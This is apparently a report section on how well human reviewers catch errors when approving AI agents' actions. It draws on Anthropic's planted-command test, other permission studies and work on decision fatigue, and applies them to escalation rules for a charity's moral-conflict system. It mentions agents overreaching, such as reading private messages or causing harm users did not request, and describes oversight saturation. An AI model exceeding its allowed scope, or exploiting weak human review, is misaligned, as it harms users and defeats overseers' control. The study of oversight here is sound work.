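Most of the charity's totals assume that a reviewer corrects every wrong default in the queue. Bachar and colleagues make the same assumption in their cost formula for content moderation. But people click through familiar requests, misread evidence and get tired, and a trigger that sends them more cases may make these problems worse. To judge a trigger, the charity therefore needs to know how many errors reach reviewers and how many of those the reviewers notice.

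### Anthropic's test of human approvals

Anthropic measured this for Claude Code in 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt was replaced with the text of a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

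The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped the command, and subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

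The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5% of those it missed. If a tester had checked everything the classifier allowed, the share of commands blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether it placed the commands at random. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so part of the drop may come from quick clickers being overrepresented after 50 prompts, rather than from fatigue.

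In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Plans are fewer and easier to compare with what the user wanted. Rejecting a plan can also be a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at least once bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, links 105 of them to user review. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without being asked, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Some reports fell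 in both groups.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to a moral hybrid. The testers weren't risking their own codebase, and approving commands interrupted their work, whereas reviewing conflicts would be the charity staff's main task. An expert could recognise the planted command as a security risk, but many moral conflicts have no answer that experts would recognise as right. Anthropic was also assessing its own product. In a separate comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose the mode themselves, so the users and tasks may also have differed.

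### Adding the catch rate to the rule

The catch rate s is the share of wrong defaults that a reviewer reverses after seeing them. (In Chow's rule, the same letter stood for the model's confidence.) The catch rate appeared as a in the test for allowing appeals. If reviewers never reverse a sound default, that test simplifies, and a conflict is worth escalating when

q × s × L > C.

At the charity, a serious error is as bad as 100 reviews and an ordinary one as bad as 5. With perfect reviewers, 120 conflicts a day pass this test. With s at 13.6%, the expected benefit of reviewing a serious conflict is equivalent to 0.85 reviews in the weakest margin band, 2.5 in the middle band and 6.8 in the strongest. For ordinary conflicts it is never more than 0.34, so only the 32 serious conflicts in the upper two bands are worth reviewing. Reviewing just those brings the total daily loss from errors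 and reviewing to the equivalent of 1,350 reviews, compared with 1,440 if staff review nothing, 1,383 if they keep reviewing all 120, and 1,644 if they review all 400 conflicts.

Catch rates were much higher in other experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 actions by an AI agent, half of them unsafe. Some actions looked harmless but broke the user's instructions because of an earlier step, such as sending an auditor a file that the agent had built from data the user wanted to keep private. Reviewers stopped 45% of the unsafe actions when they saw a short prompt, and 76% when they saw a screen that quoted the user's instructions, showed the exact action and explained in one sentence what the earlier steps had led to. Most of the improvement came from the extra information,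 since reviewers who saw the same facts in a plain log stopped 67.5%. The study was too small to establish that the screen worked better than the log.

In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

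The next table applies this rule to the charity with each of these rates, taking C as fixed.

| Catch rate s | Where the rate was measured | Reviews worth doing | Daily cost of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Assumed in earlier totals | 120 | 260 |
| 76% | Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 120 | 575 |
| 60% | Yan, approving every action | 120 | 785 |
| 45% | Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 120 | 975 |
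| 17% | Anthropic, early in a session | 80 | 1,316 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic, all testers | 32 | 1,350 |
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 10 | 1,425 |

The best queue stays the same as the catch rate s falls from 100% to 40%, although the cost almost quadruples. In that range, a charity that doesn't know its catch rate will still choose the right cases but will badly overestimate how much good the reviews do. Below 40%, it will also review too many cases.

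The charity can't see this problem in its own records. If reviewers notice only 13.6% of errors, they will overturn about 7% of defaults in the strongest band, where careful review would overturn 50%. Staff might then conclude that the model's strong objections are nearly always wrong. If they used 7% as q in the formula, multiplying by s would count the reviewers' mistakes twice. The charity should estimate q from a sample that people review slowly, and s from planted conflicts whose answers it already knows. With 150 planted cases, it could estimate a catch rate near 70% to within about 7 percentage points.

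Reviewers may also catch more errors because they are more suspicious of every case. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with the short prompt denied 8% of the harmless actions, while those with the best screen denied 14%. If the charity's reviewers reversed 14% of the 88 sound defaults among their 120 cases, they would make about 12 new errors a day, which the table does not include.

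The wording of the question determines which way a careless reviewer errs. In Claude Code, a habitual click lets the command run. If the charity's screen asks staff to confirm a refusal, a habitual click leaves the default in place, and the review achieves nothing. If it asks "Release the address?", a habitual "yes" gives the address away. If all 48 serious conflicts in the weakest band were refusals and 45 of them were right, reviewers who approved as readily as Anthropic's testers would wrongly release about 39 addresses a day.

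### Spending more time on each case

Reviewers take longer when they have better evidence to read. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short prompt and 33.2 seconds with the best screen. So in the same staff time, the charity could do 120 quick reviews with a 45% catch rate or about 60 careful ones with a 76% catch rate.

If the conflicts with the highest expected loss go first, the 120 quick reviews prevent losses worth about 585 and the 60 careful ones about 815. The careful reviews prevent more because the cases they leave out have the lowest expected loss. If all conflicts were equally serious and equally likely to be wrong, the quick reviews would prevent more, because 120 × 45% is more than 60 × 76%.

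*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have very serious consequences, notes that the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the time reviewers have. If a careful check at the charity includes a call to the ambulance control room and takes four minutes, one person with six free hours can do 90 a day. When more cases arrive, reviewers usually spend less time on each. They then miss more errors, but managers only see the ones they catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure.

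### Does volume itself make people worse?

The evidence that people review worse as the number of cases grows is mixed. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 studies, 13 of them in healthcare. One of the studies analysed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day.

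The best evidence against decision fatigue comes from a job much like the charity's. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses on Sweden's national medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care. Unlike most earlier work, the study had its hypotheses and tests fixed in advance. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would fall back on the rating they used most often and would rate cases as more urgent to be safe. They compared nurses near the end of the morning shift with nurses starting the afternoon shift while the two shifts overlapped, and calls before breaks with calls after them. In every main test, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

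Those records contain no correct answers, so the nurses could have become less accurate without changing their ratings in the predicted ways. Nurses also spend minutes talking to each caller, while a Claude Code user may spend a second on a prompt. Fatigue may matter less when the work forces the reviewer to engage with each case.

The mix of cases may matter as much as their number. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People sorted 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were smooth. This is the opposite of the usual finding in airport screening, where people miss rare targets. Accuracy did not fall over the 150 images. In the groups with an uneven mix, a switch to the other answer was more likely to be wrong after a long run of identical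 answers, perhaps because people expected a more even mix.

Most defaults in the charity's queue are right. If the galaxy result holds there, reviewers would overturn too many sound defaults, and if the airport result holds, they would miss too many wrong ones. Either way, the trigger affects what share of the wrong defaults reviewers catch, because it determines the mix of right and wrong defaults they see. Pesenti and colleagues found that existing methods for choosing cases can produce very lopsided queues. On chest X-rays, where 3% of the training images showed the condition, three methods that sent about a tenth of cases to people sent them between 38% and 48% of all the images that showed it.

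Shortening the queue doesn't necessarily help either. In a second group of Yan's study, a model let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10, including all 7 that were out of bounds, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the out-of-bounds actions, slightly less than the group that saw all 18 actions. A third group first wrote their own rules for kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. The session took about 11 minutes, so the study can't show what happens over a working day.

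### When more review catches less

If accuracy falls with volume, sending more cases to a reviewer can catch fewer errors in total. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 cases, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to 20%. When the guard sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. At the best setting, it sent 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan emphasises that the result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a measure of how fast real people tire.

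The charity example shows the same effect with a slower decline, again using invented numbers. Suppose its reviewer has a catch rate of 90% for up to 100 cases a day, and each case beyond 100 lowers the rate for the whole day's queue by 0.2 percentage points.

| Escalate | Reviews | Wrong defaults in queue | Catch rate | Errors found | Daily cost of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin above 0.9 | 50 | 25 | 90% | 22.5 | 950 |
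| Every serious conflict | 80 | 12 | 90% | 10.8 | 440 |
| q × L above C | 120 | 32 | 86% | 27.5 | 442 |
| Margin above 0.7 | 160 | 45 | 78% | 35.1 | 758 |
| Every conflict | 400 | 60 | 30% | 18.0 | 1,408 |

Reviewing every conflict gives the reviewer 15 more errors to find than a margin threshold of 0.7 does, but the reviewer finds 17 fewer. Reviewing every conflict also costs almost as much as having no review.

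The 40 ordinary conflicts that separate the second and third rows no longer pay for themselves. Each is worth about 2 reviews, but every case past the hundredth also makes the reviewer slightly worse at all the others. With losses of 1,300 in the queue, a drop of 0.2 points costs 2.6 reviews. The rule therefore needs another term. If one more case lowers the catch rate by k, and the cases already in the queue have a combined expected loss of Q, the case is worth adding when

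q × s × L > C + k × Q.

On these figures, the best queue has exactly 100 cases, made up of the 80 serious conflicts and 20 of the ordinary ones with strong objections. The loss from conflicts is then 415 a day. Audits of cases where the rule and the model agree would have to use some of the same 100 places.

### Reviewing as many as staff can handle

A fixed threshold sends more cases to review on busy days, when reviewers are least able to review them well. The alternative is to fix the number of reviews at what staff can do properly and choose the cases with the highest expected loss.

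Suppose a cold spell doubles the charity's conflicts to 800, in the usual proportions. There would be 120 wrong defaults, 24 of them serious, and the losses would come to 2,880 if nobody reviewed any of the conflicts.

| Policy | Reviews | Catch rate | Loss prevented | Cost of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every conflict with q × L above C | 240 | 62% | 1,612 | 1,508 |
| The first 100 of those to arrive | 100 | 90% | 975 | 2,005 |
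| The 100 with the highest q × L | 100 | 90% | 1,823 | 1,157 |
| The 200 with the highest q × L, shared by two people | 200 | 90% | 2,250 | 830 |

A limit on reviews helps only if the charity also ranks the cases. Reviewing the first 100 to arrive is worse than overloading the reviewer, because many of those cases are ordinary and many serious ones come later. Ranking prevents more loss than the fixed threshold does, with fewer than half the reviews. But it still leaves 60 serious conflicts unreviewed, and the default is wrong in about four of them, so the charity gains a lot by calling in a second person on such days.

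Callers can't wait until evening to learn where they rank, so the charity would have to adjust its threshold during the day. On an ordinary day the hundredth case has an expected loss of 2.5 reviews, and on the doubled day 6.25. If calls are arriving at twice the usual rate by mid-morning, staff could stop reviewing ordinary conflicts and save their time for serious ones.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained a program to decide whether to escalate a case, based on the case itself and the number of cases the person has already reviewed. The designer sets a minimum and a maximum for the number of reviews. In tests on image classification, the program was more accurate than methods that assume people never tire. The tests used simulated reviewers whose accuracy rose during a warm-up and then fell, so the results show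 that such a policy works if the assumed accuracy curve is right.

Ranking also treats similar cases differently. On an ordinary day, the charity reviews every serious conflict with a weak objection. On the day when the caseload doubles, it reviews only 36 of 96, so a caller in danger may get a second look one day and an automatic refusal the next. A fixed threshold treats callers no better if it leaves reviewers so exhausted that they confirm everything. The charity could keep a short list of compulsory reviews and rank the rest, but it would need enough staff on call to cover that list on its busiest day.

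### An experiment on moral conflicts

The studies above disagree partly because they changed several things at once. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among dozens of safe ones while doing other work, whereas Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw six bad requests in twelve and had no other task. An experiment on moral conflicts should vary the number of cases and the share of wrong defaults separately.

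Researchers could collect conflicts from a working hybrid, have a careful panel settle them, and drop those that split the panel, since these have no wrong default to catch. They would then randomly assign trained reviewers to 40, 120 or 240 cases a day, with 15% or 50% of the defaults wrong, for at least a week. Reviewers would have no other duties and would see the same evidence as they would at work. Distinguishing a 70% catch rate from a 50% one takes about 90 wrong defaults per group if the judgments are independent. Because one person's judgments tend to be correlated, 20 reviewers per group would be safer than five who each do four times as much.

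The order of cases also has to be random. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but if the effect is real, a few planted errors spread through the day might keep reviewers alert as well as measure how well they catch errors.

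The researchers should record the catch rate, the number of defaults wrongly reversed, and the time spent on each case. If the catch rate is about the same at 40 and 240 cases a day, the charity can keep a fixed threshold and hire enough reviewers for the workload. If it falls steeply as volume rises, the charity should set a daily limit and rank its conflicts. If the share of wrong defaults affects the catch rate more than volume does, a trigger that sends fewer sound defaults to review would help reviewers catch more errors as well as shorten their queue. If reviewers catch less than about a sixth of the errors even at 40 cases a day, the charity should spend the money on better rules, because by its own figures not even every serious conflict would be worth reviewing.
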